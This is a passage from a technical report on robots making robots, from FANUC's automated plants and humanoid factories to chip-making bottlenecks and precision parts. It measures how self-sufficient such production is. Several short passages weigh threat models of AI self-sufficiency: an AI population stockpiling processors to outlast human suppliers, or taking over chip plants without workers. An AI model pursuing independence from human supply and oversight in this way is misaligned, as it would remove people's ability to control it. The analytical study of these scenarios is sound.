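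Buying a printer also saved people the trouble of finding the parts. In Darwin's Theories Blog's *History of desktop 3D printing* (2026), the blogger describes giving up on collecting parts for a RepRap and later buying kits and a ready-built printer. The exchange that Bowyer designed had a gap, because people could get the printed goods they wanted from a factory-made printer without helping a RepRap to reproduce.

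## How far robot factories run by AI make their own robots

A RepRap prints some of its own parts, but people assemble it. In robot factories, machines also do some of the assembly. Companies often call this "robots making robots", a phrase that can describe a plant where a robot bolts a motor into another robot's arm or one where a robot carries boxes to the people who do the bolting. To compare such plants, an assessor has to ask separately who designs the robots, who makes the parts, who assembles them, and who restarts the line after it stops.

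### Four shares of the work

The design share is the proportion of drawings, tolerances, jigs and process plans that AI produces and that go into production without an engineer's correction. The best evidence would be each drawing's revision history, showing who or what made every change. When a company says it designed a robot "in-house", it means its own staff did the work, with or without AI, so the claim doesn't show how large the design share is.

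The closure ratio is the share of a robot's parts that the factory makes itself, preferably calculated by part type. An assessor needs the complete parts list and the purchase records to calculate it. The term "in-house" is ambiguous here too, because a factory that assembles motors from bought magnets, wire and bearings can claim to make its motors in-house.

For assembly, an assessor would count the operations that join one part to another and find the proportion that machines complete without anyone touching the product. The assessor would count carrying parts between stations separately, because a conveyor belt can do it and it takes far less skill than fitting them. A log from every station would be good evidence, but a short promotional video would not, since an editor can cut out the person who steps in after a failure.

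Control covers scheduling, running the machines, inspection and recovery from faults. The time a line runs without people is a useful first measure, but it depends on both how rarely faults occur and how well the system handles them. Suppose an assembly line stops 100 times in a month. It clears 95 of the stoppages itself, in two minutes each, and a technician spends four hours on each of the other five. The line clears 95 per cent of the stoppages itself, but these account for only 14 per cent of the total time spent clearing stoppages. Without the technician, the first of the other five faults would have ended production.

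In all four cases it also matters whether AI or ordinary automation does the work. An industrial arm can repeat a programmed movement without any AI, but an engineer has to write a new program when the product changes. A factory could therefore assemble nearly everything by machine and still depend on people for every new product. If AI wrote the programs, the same arms would count as doing AI-directed fabrication.

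### FANUC's robots and the machines that make their parts

In the mid-1970s Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry supported a study of "unmanned manufacturing". According to Freitas and Zachary, its stated goals included a factory capable of "expansion, self-diagnosis and self-reproduction". A crew of ten would do the work of about 750 people and make some 2,000 different parts.

At a Tokyo robotics conference in September 1980, FANUC, which makes robots and computer controls for machine tools, announced its own plan for a new plant near Lake Yamanaka, where minicomputer-controlled robots would build other robots with almost no human intervention. In the first year, 100 supervisory staff would oversee production of about $70 million worth of robots and other equipment. Within five years, the plant would produce $300 million worth with 200 people, less than a tenth of the workforce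 of an ordinary factory with the same output. The plant might also use some of its own robots to expand, which would make it a modest example of growth as well as production.

These were forecasts. The company history in FANUC's *Integrated Report 2025* (2025) records a narrower achievement in 1980, when machining at a new Fuji factory continued through the night with nobody present. This unattended work made parts but did not include assembly. In 2002 FANUC began using robot cells that could run for 720 hours, or 30 days, without people. That figure doesn't show whether the cells could recover from faults or seldom had any.

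FANUC's present factories do much more. Its corporate profile describes automated systems in which many of its robots assemble robots (FANUC, 2026). The finished robots travel automatically to a test area for automatic testing, a period of continuous running and an inspection. Elsewhere, robot cells run through nights and weekends, machining parts for robots. Robots also measure pressed parts, trim castings, paint, and load the lathes that cut motor parts. FANUC makes its own motors, the sensors for them, the amplifiers that drive them, and the robots' controllers. In one of its electronics factories, robots do every step from fitting circuit boards and cooling fans into enclosures to testing the result.

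FANUC spreads the work over four sites in Japan, so the choice of boundary changes the result. The motor sensors come from Kagoshima Prefecture, while robot assembly takes place in Yamanashi and Ibaraki. The motors, sensors and many of the controllers would count as imported if an assessor drew the boundary around one robot assembly building, but not if it included all four sites. Parts that FANUC buys from suppliers would count as imported either way, presumably including the chips on its circuit boards. FANUC mentions die-casting for motor parts but only machining for robot parts, so the rough castings for the arms may also come from elsewhere.

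A replicating factory would also have to make its production equipment, and Ford's River Rouge plant fell short on this. FANUC does better because it sells three kinds of production machine: a compact machining centre, a plastic-moulding machine and a wire cutter that customers use to shape dies and moulds. It makes the plastic parts of its robots on its own moulding machines. But its factories also depend on lathes, presses and die-casting equipment, none of which it sells.

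FANUC has also automated the assembly of robots, its highest-volume complex machine, further than the assembly of the production machines that cut and mould the robots' parts. Workers fit heavy units of the production machines together using collaborative robots, which are arms safe enough to operate beside people. Many such arms also help workers assemble spindles. A factory that had to copy everything inside its boundary would have to build these production machines as well as the robots.

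FANUC builds enough robots to make automating their production worthwhile. When the company completed its 750,000th robot, the International Federation of Robotics put its production at about 8,000 a month, with capacity for 11,000. FANUC's total shipments reached a million in 2023.

Staff numbers are harder to compare with the 1980 plan. FANUC and its subsidiaries had 10,113 employees in March 2025 and annual sales of ¥797 billion, or roughly half a million dollars per employee. The plan for the Yamanashi plant implied $700,000 per person at first and $1.5 million after five years, in the dollars of the time. The lower company figure doesn't show that the plan failed, because the company total includes salespeople, researchers and repair staff in more than 100 countries. Counting only factory staff leaves these people out and can make the workforce look small.

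FANUC doesn't say how much of its factory control involves AI. It uses AI in its products, but a line that assembles thousands of similar arms a month could run well on fixed programs. So although its factories are the strongest evidence here that robots can make robots, they are rather weak evidence that AI can direct them.

### Humanoids in humanoid factories

FANUC's engineers arrange the work around the robots, whereas the makers of humanoid robots hope to build machines with legs, hands and an AI model that can take over jobs in places laid out for people. If humanoids could do every job in the plants that build them, the assembly and control shares would both rise sharply.

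Customers' accounts are a useful check on what these companies announce. In February 2025 Brett Adcock, the head of the American company Figure, wrote of its deal with BMW that Figure had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations". A BMW spokesman told Fortune (2025) that only one Figure robot was working in the carmaker's South Carolina plant at any given time, handling parts outside production hours. BMW Group has since called the pilot, which Adcock says lasted 11 months, a success, so he seems to have exaggerated the scale of a real deployment. The next model, Figure 03, will work in logistics at the plant, putting parts in the order the line needs them.

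The Chinese company UBTech opened a humanoid factory in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026 under the slogan "robots making robots". Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that two of its humanoid models unstack goods, stack pallets, load and carry alongside human staff. *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* (曹, 2026), a German-language report of UBTech's announcement, states that the humanoids handle materials, while final assembly relies on collaborative arms, driverless carts, rotating worktables and power-assisted manipulators, lifting devices that a person normally guides.

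So the slogan is accurate, but the humanoids do the work that needs the least skill with the product itself. The assembly share at Liuzhou could still be high if the collaborative arms do most of the joining. UBTech has not published how many operations people perform, and Kanchwala (2026) writes in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* that the robots "assist" with manufacturing, testing and storage during the current phase.

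UBTech and the German firm Siemens developed software that schedules production, directs deliveries and monitors the warehouse. UBTech calls the scheduling system a "smart brain". The two companies also simulated the line's workstations, shelves and carts before building it. Planning and tracking are part of control, but factories can automate both without AI, and neither includes diagnosing faults such as a seized robot elbow.

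In March 2025, Figure announced in *BotQ* that its humanoids would help build other humanoids that year, both by carrying materials and by assembling key components. When Figure reported on the factory in April 2026, it listed internal research, data collection, housework and the development of commercial jobs as uses for the robots it had made, but not work on its own production line. The omission is only weak evidence that Figure missed its goal, since a few robots may work there, but the company would probably have mentioned meeting such a prominent promise.

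According to the 2025 announcement, Figure designed nearly the whole robot itself, including motors, sensors and electronics. It assembles the actuators (the motorised joints), hands, batteries and complete robots in its own building. Outside vendors make most of the parts, so much of Figure's in-house production is assembly. By 2026 it had inspected and approved hundreds of suppliers.

Two of the automated steps that Figure describes do not use humanoids. One machine dispenses grease into gearboxes because it controls the position and amount better than a person with a grease gun. A robot picks up, scans and tests battery cells because it is faster. Engineers decide how to divide the assembly into stations, choose the tools and design the fixtures. An AI system that took over those decisions would raise the design share even if no humanoids worked in the factory.

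Figure also changed how its suppliers make parts. Parts that took more than a week on a computer-controlled cutting machine now take under 20 seconds in steel moulds. This greatly helps throughput closure but makes replication harder in another way. A cutting machine can make many shapes, including parts for other machines, whereas each mould makes only one shape and must itself be made.

Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, is at an earlier stage. Elon Musk told investors in October 2026 that "early production" had begun in Fremont, California. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that most of a line designed to build a million robots a year is in place, but Musk expects it to take a year or more to reach that rate. The first robots will collect training data, according to *特斯拉人形机器人产线双线推进* (胡, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Tesla then plans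 to use Optimus in its factories, starting with simple tasks.

Musk says that Optimus has more than 10,000 separate parts, nearly all of them new, and that Tesla has to do much of the work itself because no supply chain exists. Even so, outside suppliers make the circuit boards and power electronics that Tesla designs. Tesla's design share is therefore high for these components, but its part-making share is low.

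*Humanoid robots fuel growth of related industries* (People's Daily Online, 2026) includes a photograph of staff testing humanoids at a plant in Foshan that the Chinese firm Leju Robotics helped set up. An account of automation should cover testing, which is easy to forget, because a copy that nobody has tested may not work.

### Capacity is not output

Announcements about these plants usually lead with capacity. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) reports that UBTech's plant can make 10,000 robots a year, or one every ten minutes. The two figures agree if the line runs for about 1,670 hours a year, or roughly one eight-hour shift on 208 days. Each robot then goes through more than four hours of testing, so at that pace at least 24 robots must be under test at any moment.

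UBTech sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, but only 921 were full-size models. The new plant mainly makes large industrial models, and its capacity is more than five times the rate at which UBTech sold full-size ones. Whether the plant runs at full capacity will depend as much on demand as on its machines.

Figure reported in April 2026 that it had gone from building one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days, and had delivered more than 350. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*, reports that the company had built its 1,000th Figure 03 by early November. That is at most 650 robots in about six months, or between three and four a day, compared with 24 a day at one an hour. The hourly rate is a cycle time that the line has reached, and it shouldn't be used to estimate how fast the factory could copy anything.

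| Plant | Stated capacity | Latest output or sales | Work for humanoids on their own line |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBTech, Liuzhou | 10,000 a year | Opened September 2026; company sold 921 full-size robots from January to June | Stacking, loading and carrying |
| Figure, BotQ | 12,000 a year | 1,000th Figure 03 by November 2026 | Assembly and carrying promised for 2025; not among the uses listed in April 2026 |
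| Tesla, Fremont | 1 million a year | "Early production" in October 2026 | Simple factory tasks planned |

Figure does publish some data on quality, which is more useful than data on capacity. More than 80 per cent of its robots pass the end-of-line tests at the first attempt, as do 99.3 per cent of its battery packs. Each robot goes through over 80 functional tests. If there were 80 independent, equally difficult tests, a robot would need a 99.7 per cent chance of passing each one to have an 80 per cent chance of passing them all. Up to one robot in five needs someone to find and correct a fault, and that work should be counted in the fault-recovery share.

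Figure has automated part of that too. Its diagnostic system can trace the cause of a failure within minutes, and a robot with a minor fault can reduce its performance or recover and keep working. These abilities apply to robots in use and don't mean that the production line can repair itself. Figure is also expanding its service organisation, which reports faults from the field to its engineers.

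### Robot hands and tests of skill

Hands are a likely reason why humanoids carry parts more than they assemble them. People in the industry told Yicai that the dexterous hand had contributed to delays in the third version of Optimus. Figure says that the hand of its next robot, Figure 04, has more actuators than an entire earlier robot and can track its fingertips to within about a millimetre. These specifications don't measure dexterity, which Figure could show by reporting how many connectors the hand plugs in, or bearings it seats, without damaging them.

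FANUC's robot arms assemble other arms without human-like hands because its engineers choose designs that suit automated production. Better hands would therefore matter most for jobs nobody has redesigned for machines, and for factories that change products too often to justify the redesign. Speed also matters. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reports that people in car plants were still faster than walking robots in August 2026.

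Figure has published a test of a different kind of manipulation, housework. Its AI model Helix 2.5 controlled humanoids in 30 homes that were new to them, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and they finished the whole task in 56 per cent of trials. A model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour finished 9 per cent.

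The gap between the two models is good evidence that such recordings help robots cope with new surroundings. It is much weaker evidence about their ability to make machines. A factory can put each part in a known place, so robots there may need less adaptability than in an unfamiliar bedroom. But assembly needs more precision than housework. A towel folded two centimetres out of line is still folded, while a shaft a tenth of a millimetre too wide for its bearing won't go in. A robot could improve greatly at housework without getting any better at tight fits, or the reverse.

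Tests that revealed progress in making machines would end with a working part or mechanism. To test engineering design, an assessor could give an AI system a part that keeps failing and a list of the factory's machines, and ask for a replacement that those machines can make. The score would be the share of replacements that survive the original load. A test that only compared the AI's drawing with an engineer's could reward a part that looks good but can't be clamped for machining.

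In the test of machining instructions, the AI would receive a drawing and a block of metal and write the program for the cutting machine. Simulation can catch a program that would drive the tool into the clamp. It is less reliable at predicting whether a thin wall will bend under the cutter, so the test should measure finished parts and count scrap and broken tools. In the test of assembly planning, the AI would work out the order of operations from loose parts and their drawings. A poor plan might close the housing before the last gear is inside. Carrying out the plan on a real machine would show whether the tools can reach every screw.

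An AI system can score well on separate tests and still run a factory poorly. If it succeeded at design, machining and assembly 90 per cent of the time each, and the failures were independent, it would complete all three only 73 per cent of the time. The chance of a failure grows with the number of parts, and an industrial arm like the PUMA has about 500.

| Chance of fitting each part correctly | Arms with all 500 parts correct |
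|---|---|
| 99% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 95% |

These figures assume that the robot never detects a mistake. If it fits 99 per cent of parts correctly at the first attempt, and detects and corrects 99 per cent of its errors, only one part in 10,000 stays wrong, and 95 per cent of the arms are assembled correctly. Fault recovery can make up for many first-attempt mistakes, so manipulation tests should record whether the robot detected each failure and what it did next, as well as its success rate.

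### An audit of FANUC

FANUC is the best-documented candidate for an audit because it names the parts it makes, the steps robots do and some of the jobs people still share with them. It publishes no percentages, and its 720-hour figure is a running time rather than a share of the work, so none of the entries below qualifies as measured. The audit counts all four Japanese sites as part of the system and people as outside it.

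| Share | What FANUC reports | Status | Record that would provide a measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Product design engineers work closely with the factories | People's leading role inferred; AI's share unknown | Revision histories of drawings, fixtures and robot programs |
| Part-making | Makes motors, amplifiers, sensors, controllers and many metal and plastic parts; buys others | Substantial share inferred; percentage unknown | Full parts list with purchase records |
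| Assembly of robots | Many of its own robots work in automated assembly systems | High share inferred; percentage unknown | Log of joining operations, with every human contact |
| Assembly of production machines | Workers and collaborative robots share heavy units and spindles | Lower share than for robots inferred; percentage unknown | The same log for each type of machine |
| Control in normal running | Unmanned machining at night and at weekends; robot cells capable of 720 hours | High share inferred for machining; unknown for assembly; AI's part unknown | Staff hours for each hour of production, and the source of each instruction |
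| Fault recovery | Monitors machines and detects changes in accuracy | Some automatic detection inferred; share of repairs unknown | Every stoppage, its length, and who or what cleared it |

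## Computer chips as imported parts

Snappy printers and the early lunar factories that Metzger's team modelled depend on imported chips, and FANUC's robots presumably do too. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, George Friedman put microelectronics at "the top of everyone's list of 'vitamin parts'". Chips are easy to import because they weigh almost nothing, and they are very hard to make, mainly because of the machines required.

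### From quartz to a packaged chip

A chip is a stack of patterned layers on a piece of silicon. *Space Solar Power Review* (1985) describes the usual sequence of manufacturing steps in a proposal for a chip factory in orbit. The sequence is broadly the same today, although the machines have changed greatly.

Most of the work of making a chip is a repeated cycle. One machine coats a thin silicon disc, called a wafer, with a film. Another adds photoresist, a plastic that changes where light strikes it. A lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern onto the photoresist, a chemical washes part of the photoresist away, and an etching machine removes the uncovered film. In 1985 a wafer typically went through this cycle more than ten times, and advanced chips now need many more.

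| Step | What happens | What a chip plant usually buys |
|---|---|---|
| Purifying silicon | Refiners turn quartz into silicon with almost no foreign atoms | Finished silicon, already in the form of wafers |
| Making wafers | A furnace draws one large crystal out of molten silicon, and saws slice it | Finished wafers |
| Deposition | A furnace or vacuum chamber lays down a thin film | Chambers, pumps and very pure gases |
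| Lithography | Light prints the circuit pattern in the photoresist | Lithography machines, pattern masks and photoresist |
| Etching and doping | Plasma cuts the pattern into the film, and a beam of charged atoms adds impurities that change how the silicon conducts | Plasma etchers, ion implanters and more gases |
| Testing | Probes check the chips on the wafer | Inspection and test machines |
| Packaging | A saw separates the chips, and machines fix each one to a base with electrical contacts | Bonding machines, bases and sealing materials |

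Every step of chipmaking needs equipment from some other specialised industry, and lithography needs the most. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. According to Converge Digest, a powerful laser heats a droplet of tin to almost 220,000°C, which produces ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The light reflects off a mask that carries the pattern. The German firm Zeiss supplies the optics. To build this machine itself, a factory would first have to be able to make high-power lasers and extremely accurate mirrors, and then the equipment for making those.

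It would also need time. ASML spent a decade on research and development before it shipped the first modules to Intel in December 2023 (Middleton, 2024, *5 things you should know about High NA EUV lithography*). Each machine weighs 150 tons, travels in 250 crates and takes 250 engineers six months to assemble, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's High-NA chipmaking tool will cost $380 million*. If all 250 work throughout, that is 125 years of labour per machine. At the 20 machines a year that ASML planned to reach by 2028, assembly alone would take 2,500 engineers working full time. An AI system that ran a chip plant without any staff would still depend on these engineers whenever it needed another machine.

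### What a new plant costs

SpaceX and Tesla are planning a chip plant in Texas, Terafab, that would supply Tesla's humanoid robots among other products. The first phase would cost more than $16.8 billion and create 3,000 jobs, or about $5.6 million per job (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County*, 2026). The total investment could reach $119 billion (TechRadar, *Elon Musk's giant Texas chip factory just got a $16.8 billion commitment*). The plant has yet to make a chip, but the planned spending is not out of line with what other companies spend. Samsung had invested about $40 billion in Texas by September 2025 (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Semiconductor Innovation Fund Grant To Samsung Austin Semiconductor*, 2025).

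Chip companies normally make processors and memory in separate plants, then package and test them in others. Terafab would do all of this on one campus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*. If an assessor drew the boundary around the campus, much more of a finished chip would be made inside it than inside most plants.

The campus would still import its production equipment. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026), a Hungarian report from October, names ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron as companies that have reportedly begun to receive orders. Lam and Tokyo Electron make deposition and etching machines, and KLA makes inspection machines. Many more firms are involved, because each of these companies has its own suppliers, such as Zeiss for ASML.

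Packaging looks like the easiest stage for a growing system to take over. *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Semiconductor Innovation Fund Grant To SpaceX* (2025) describes an expansion of SpaceX's existing packaging and research site involving more than $280 million and 400 jobs. That is about $700,000 per job, an eighth of Terafab's figure. Investment per job is only a rough guide to difficulty, but a gap this large probably reflects how much more equipment it takes to make wafers than to package the chips.

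### Tons of equipment for ounces of chips

Friedman thought that designers choosing what a replicating factory should make ought to compare the weight of the equipment with the weight of its product. Chips compare very badly because it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of them. He concluded that making chips was a poor choice, at least early in a factory's development.

Freitas and Merkle quantify the same idea with a ratio of about 35,000 to 1, which they get by dividing "several tons" by "several ounces". A metric ton is about 35,300 ounces, so the ratio is one ton to one ounce and doesn't come from weighing any particular machine.

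Their estimate that such a machine could make its own weight in chips in 24 days also implies unrealistically heavy chips. At one chip a minute, the machine would make about 35,000 chips in that time, so if it weighed a ton, each chip would have to weigh an ounce. A bare chip is much lighter. If it weighed one gram, the machine would need a million minutes, or nearly two years, which strengthens Friedman's argument.

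Freitas and Merkle argue that his conclusion applies only to large machines. They contrast the chip-maker with a molecular arm proposed by the engineer K. Eric Drexler. The arm would have about 50 parts, so it would weigh only about 50 times as much as each part it made. At a million atoms a second, it could process its own weight in four seconds. Nobody has built the arm, so they are comparing a real industry with a theoretical design.

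A high ratio doesn't by itself prevent replication, since one chip plant can supply many machines. Its effect depends on the size of the whole system. Suppose the smallest workable chip plant weighs 5,000 tons. It would make up 98 per cent of every copy if the rest of the factory weighed 100 tons, but only 1 per cent if the rest weighed 500,000 tons. Metzger and colleagues take advantage of this by putting the Moon's lithography machines in a single laboratory and sending the chips to other sites. They accept that the sites would then form a network of industries in which no single site could copy itself. Chip-making therefore favours a large, spread-out system over a compact seed.

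### NASA's seven-ton electronics plant

The 1980 NASA team included a chip plant in its design for a compact, 100-ton lunar seed factory. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* estimates the plant's mass at 7,000 kilograms and its power use at perhaps 20 kilowatts. ASML's latest lithography machine weighs 21 times as much as that plant and 1.5 times as much as the whole lunar factory.

Part of the gap comes from the process. *Automated Space Manufacturing Facility* (1982), another chapter of the NASA report, rules out ordinary lithography because photoresist consists mostly of hydrocarbons, which are scarce on the Moon and break down quickly in space. The chapter proposes using beams instead. A computer-controlled ion beam would add impurities exactly where they were needed, without a mask, and a laser would repair the damage to the crystal. An electron beam would evaporate aluminium to form the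 wiring, and another ion beam would do the etching. The Moon's vacuum would replace the pumps and sealed chambers that these methods require on Earth, and the plant might need less protection against dust because there would be no air to carry it.

Output accounts for more of the gap. A beam that draws a circuit traces one feature at a time, whereas a lithography machine prints a whole area at once. The chapter gives an etching speed of 10 to 300 nanometres a minute, so cutting through a layer one micrometre thick would take 3 to 100 minutes. That would be too slow for a company that sells millions of chips, but it might be fast enough for a factory that had a year to make one 2.2-ton central computer and the electronics for its robots. The chips of 1980 were also far simpler than today's.

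Optimism probably explains the rest of the gap. The only source for the 7,000 kilograms is a "personal communication", with no list of machines to support it. The chapter says it is "not clear precisely how" the plant would turn lunar silicon into pure crystals, and assumes that a way will be found. It also describes several of the beam methods as "at or beyond" the state of the art. Lasers would require imports too, because by the chapter's estimate the factory would have to process 10 to 100 tons of soil to get enough carbon for one carbon dioxide laser tube.

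Three decades later, Metzger and colleagues allowed much more mass for chip-making. Their third generation builds 80 tons of construction equipment, and their fourth sets aside 10 tons of metal to reinforce dust-free laboratories. Together these have nearly 13 times the mass of NASA's plant, without counting any lithography machines. The NASA figure may be about right for a slow line that makes crude chips in a vacuum, but nobody has tested it, and it can't be used to estimate the mass of a modern plant.

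### Chips for motors and chips for AI

A chip that controls a motor has to switch a current at the right moments, read a position sensor and follow short commands. Intel's 8086 processor, from 1978, had about 29,000 transistors (tiny switches), which is plenty for that job. Nvidia's B200, an AI processor announced in 2024, has 208 billion, about seven million times as many. A large AI model may need many such processors.

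Makers of simple chips can use larger features and older equipment. Texas Instruments, which mostly makes chips that regulate power and control machinery, is spending $700 million to expand a plant near Dallas, according to the governor's office in *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Semiconductor Innovation Fund Grant To Texas Instruments* (2026). The cost of an expansion can't fairly be compared with the cost of a new plant, but $700 million is still far more than a workshop with a few dozen robots could afford.

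A system could make control chips but not AI processors. Suppose a humanoid robot contains 40 control chips and one AI processor, and its factory starts making the control chips. Its closure ratio for chips rises from zero to 98 per cent by count, but every new robot still needs an imported processor to run its AI model. If the model runs in a distant data centre instead, the robot needs no AI processor, and the ratio reaches 100 per cent. The number of robots the AI can direct then depends on chips in the data centre, which the factory can't make. An assessor should therefore report the two kinds of chip separately and include the data centre's chips.

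Terafab would have the opposite gap. Tom's Hardware reports that all of Terafab's processors will be for AI in robots and cars or for data centres in space. Unless the plans change, Tesla will have to get the chips that drive its robots' motors elsewhere.

Control chips are the more realistic target for a small system. Metzger and colleagues expect the first lunar chips to have fewer transistors per unit area than chips from Earth, but to be good enough for machines designed around them. Even a plant making these chips would depend on Earth at first, because its lithography machines would contain chips made there.

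### Stockpiles and small plants

The simplest way around the bottleneck is to buy chips in advance. At one gram each, a million chips weigh a ton, so a robot factory could store a large supply of control chips in one room. How long a stock lasts depends on how fast the system grows. On the Moon, launch costs would eventually limit the supply, but on Earth the limit would more likely be the world's chip production. SpaceX and Tesla project that they will eventually need more than a terawatt of computing hardware a year, which exceeds today's global supply, so nobody could stockpile enough to meet that demand for several years.

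AI processors are a special case because the AI runs on them. A stock of control chips lets a factory build more robots, while the stock of AI processors limits how many copies of a model can run at once, unless the software becomes more efficient. Stockpiling processors could keep an AI population running for years after its suppliers had gone, which matters for the extinction scenarios that Vermeer's team examined. It could not support the indefinite growth that Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency requires.

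Another way is to make chips with smaller or older equipment. The ISS National Lab's *Manufacturing of Semiconductors and Thin-film Integrated Coating* describes a self-contained unit for the International Space Station that uses plasma to deposit thin-film electrical devices directly in the required pattern. It runs autonomously, but it relies on replaceable gas cylinders and contains a computer.

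NASA is also developing a machine for repairs in orbit that would make electronics on demand, including circuit boards, sensors and semiconductor devices. NASA sends 7,000 pounds of spare parts to the station each year, at a cost of $70 million. The machine prints, mills and cures material, and it also has a tool for picking up and placing components, which suggests that at least some of them will arrive ready-made.

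Commercial projects in orbit mostly aim to improve chip materials, not to make chipmaking independent of Earth. SatNews' *Aegis Aerospace and United Semiconductors to Launch Orbital Manufacturing Facility* (2026) describes a platform for making high-purity semiconductor substrates, the discs on which other companies build chips. The Texas A&M Semiconductor Institute (2026) also focuses on how near-weightlessness could improve advanced semiconductor materials. If these projects succeed, chip plants on Earth would get better wafers but would still do the lithography, etching and packaging.

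NASA's *Space station automation study* judged two orbital factories, one of them for chips, "entirely feasible for the year 2000 timeframe", but did not analyse whether they would pay for themselves. No orbital chip factory was running by 2000, and O'Neill's lunar pilot plants also missed their forecast date.

A self-replicating system could plausibly use small equipment to make a few simple control chips of its own, particularly if its robots were designed to need less capable electronics, as Ellery proposes with his vacuum tubes. None of these projects offers a route to AI processors. A direct-writing machine that took one second to draw a single layer of an 8086, which has 29,000 transistors, would need about 83 days to draw a single layer of a B200, which has 208 billion.

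### Running existing plants without people

The remaining option is to keep the existing chip industry and replace its workers. An AI population could then take over working plants instead of building its own, but it would have to know how to run them.

Timothy B. Lee doubts that it would. In his conversation with Cotra, he imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears while the machines and textbooks remain. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because much of what the workers know is not in the textbooks. For example, thousands of people in Taiwan each know that a particular machine needs particular settings to avoid a particular fault.

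Cotra replies that companies will want to automate this work because it is profitable, so they will have trained AI systems on the unwritten knowledge before any such disappearance. Cotra also argues that future AI systems may be intelligent enough to rediscover the knowledge by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and experimenting efficiently.

Cotra's first reply depends on whether companies have enough reason to automate. Lee suspects that plants have already automated most routine tasks and keep people mainly to fix machines, so replacing those workers might save wages without making a plant much faster. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more plants, since the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC can't expand fast enough to meet demand for AI chips. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable. He suggests that the main obstacle may be the difficulty of moving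 unwritten knowledge to new places, which would make that knowledge both harder to get and more valuable to capture.

To automate chip work, AI companies also need data on how it is done. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, points out that AI developers can easily collect data on their own programmers, while chip researchers work for other companies and pass on their skills from master to apprentice. Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, chip research next and chip production last, because production involves so many different physical tasks.

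Terafab could remove the barrier between AI developer and chipmaker. SpaceX oversees the AI developer xAI, according to ABC News' *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (2026), so one company would own both the AI models and the plant whose workers the models might learn from.

The slowness of experiments weakens Cotra's second reply. Forethought estimates that bringing a new technology into a chip plant and producing a stock of chips takes many months. If a wrong setting showed up only in finished chips, three months later, eight attempts in a row would take two years, however capable the AI was. Plants can shorten this by testing wafers partway through and trying many settings at once. Lee's estimate of decades therefore seems too long for a very capable AI with working machines, but a delay of a year or more is easy to believe. During that time the plant would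 produce few good chips, and chips already in use would keep wearing out.

So far, the actions of Terafab's owners fit Lee's view better. Although they have an AI developer, a robot maker and billions of dollars, they are still getting their know-how from people and companies that already have it. According to HardverFokusz.hu, Terafab is licensing Intel's 14A manufacturing process and has opened talks with TSMC, which might help to build and maintain the plant in return for some of its capacity. *Musk's Terafab Scores 18 Year Intel Veteran As Foundry Manager* (Zafar, 2026) reports that Terafab hired Gary Jiang, who had spent 18 years at Intel running plants in Arizona. This is good evidence that the knowledge is valuable and hard to get from documents, but weak evidence that AI couldn't learn it, since hiring an expert is quicker for now.

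Direct measurements would help more. Cotra has suggested a research project to find out how much of TSMC's physical work is automated and which tasks people still do. Terafab will eventually provide another test, but not soon, because Intel expects to begin high-volume 14A production only in 2028 (Shilov 2026, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*). If Terafab's later phases reach a normal share of working chips with far fewer experienced engineers than the first phase did, Cotra's replies will look much stronger.

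## Precision parts, motors and materials

A factory with all the chips it needs may still be unable to make its own robots. A lathe can rough out a steel bearing ring within minutes, but the finished ring has to be too hard for ordinary cutting tools and accurate to a few micrometres (µm), or thousandths of a millimetre. Other parts, such as magnets, are fairly easy to shape, but the material is the difficulty.

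### Six parts that a machine shop usually buys

| Part | Function | Typical tolerance | Material | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling bearing | Lets a shaft turn with little friction | 8 µm on the bore, 10 µm of run-out | Hardened steel | Turning, hardening, grinding, lapping |
| Precision screw | Converts rotation into straight movement | About 23 µm over 300 mm in a common grade | Alloy steel and bearing steel | Turning, hardening, thread grinding |
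| Strain-wave gear reducer | Slows a motor and increases its torque | 5 µm of run-out | Nickel-chromium-molybdenum steel | Turning, hardening, honing, gear cutting |
| Encoder | Measures the angle of a shaft | Thousands of distinct positions per turn | Glass disc or magnetised ring, with a chip | Photographic printing or magnetising |
| Cutting tool | Removes metal | A few µm for a fine gear cutter | Tungsten carbide | Pressing and heating powder, diamond grinding |
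| Motor magnet | Provides the field that the motor's coils push against | About 50 µm | Neodymium, iron and boron | Pressing powder in a magnetic field, heating, grinding |

The bearing figures come from the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Rolling Bearings* (2024), which reproduces the international standard, and apply to an ordinary bearing with a bore of between 10 and 18 millimetres. In a finer grade, class 4, the bore tolerance is 4 µm and the run-out, which is how far the ring wobbles as it turns, is 2.5 µm. The tracks for the balls are the hardest part to make. According to MROSupply, a parts distributor, they are too hard for cutting tools by the finishing stage, so manufacturers grind them. A shop with a lathe but no furnace or grinder can therefore make something that looks like a bearing but wears out quickly.

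Robot joints need reducers because an electric motor turns too fast, and with too little torque, to move an arm directly. A strain-wave reducer, also called a harmonic drive, has a thin steel cup with teeth around the outside. An oval plug inside the cup presses its teeth into a rigid ring that has slightly more of them. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each turn of the plug moves the cup by two teeth, so the reduction is

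200 ÷ (202 − 200) = 100

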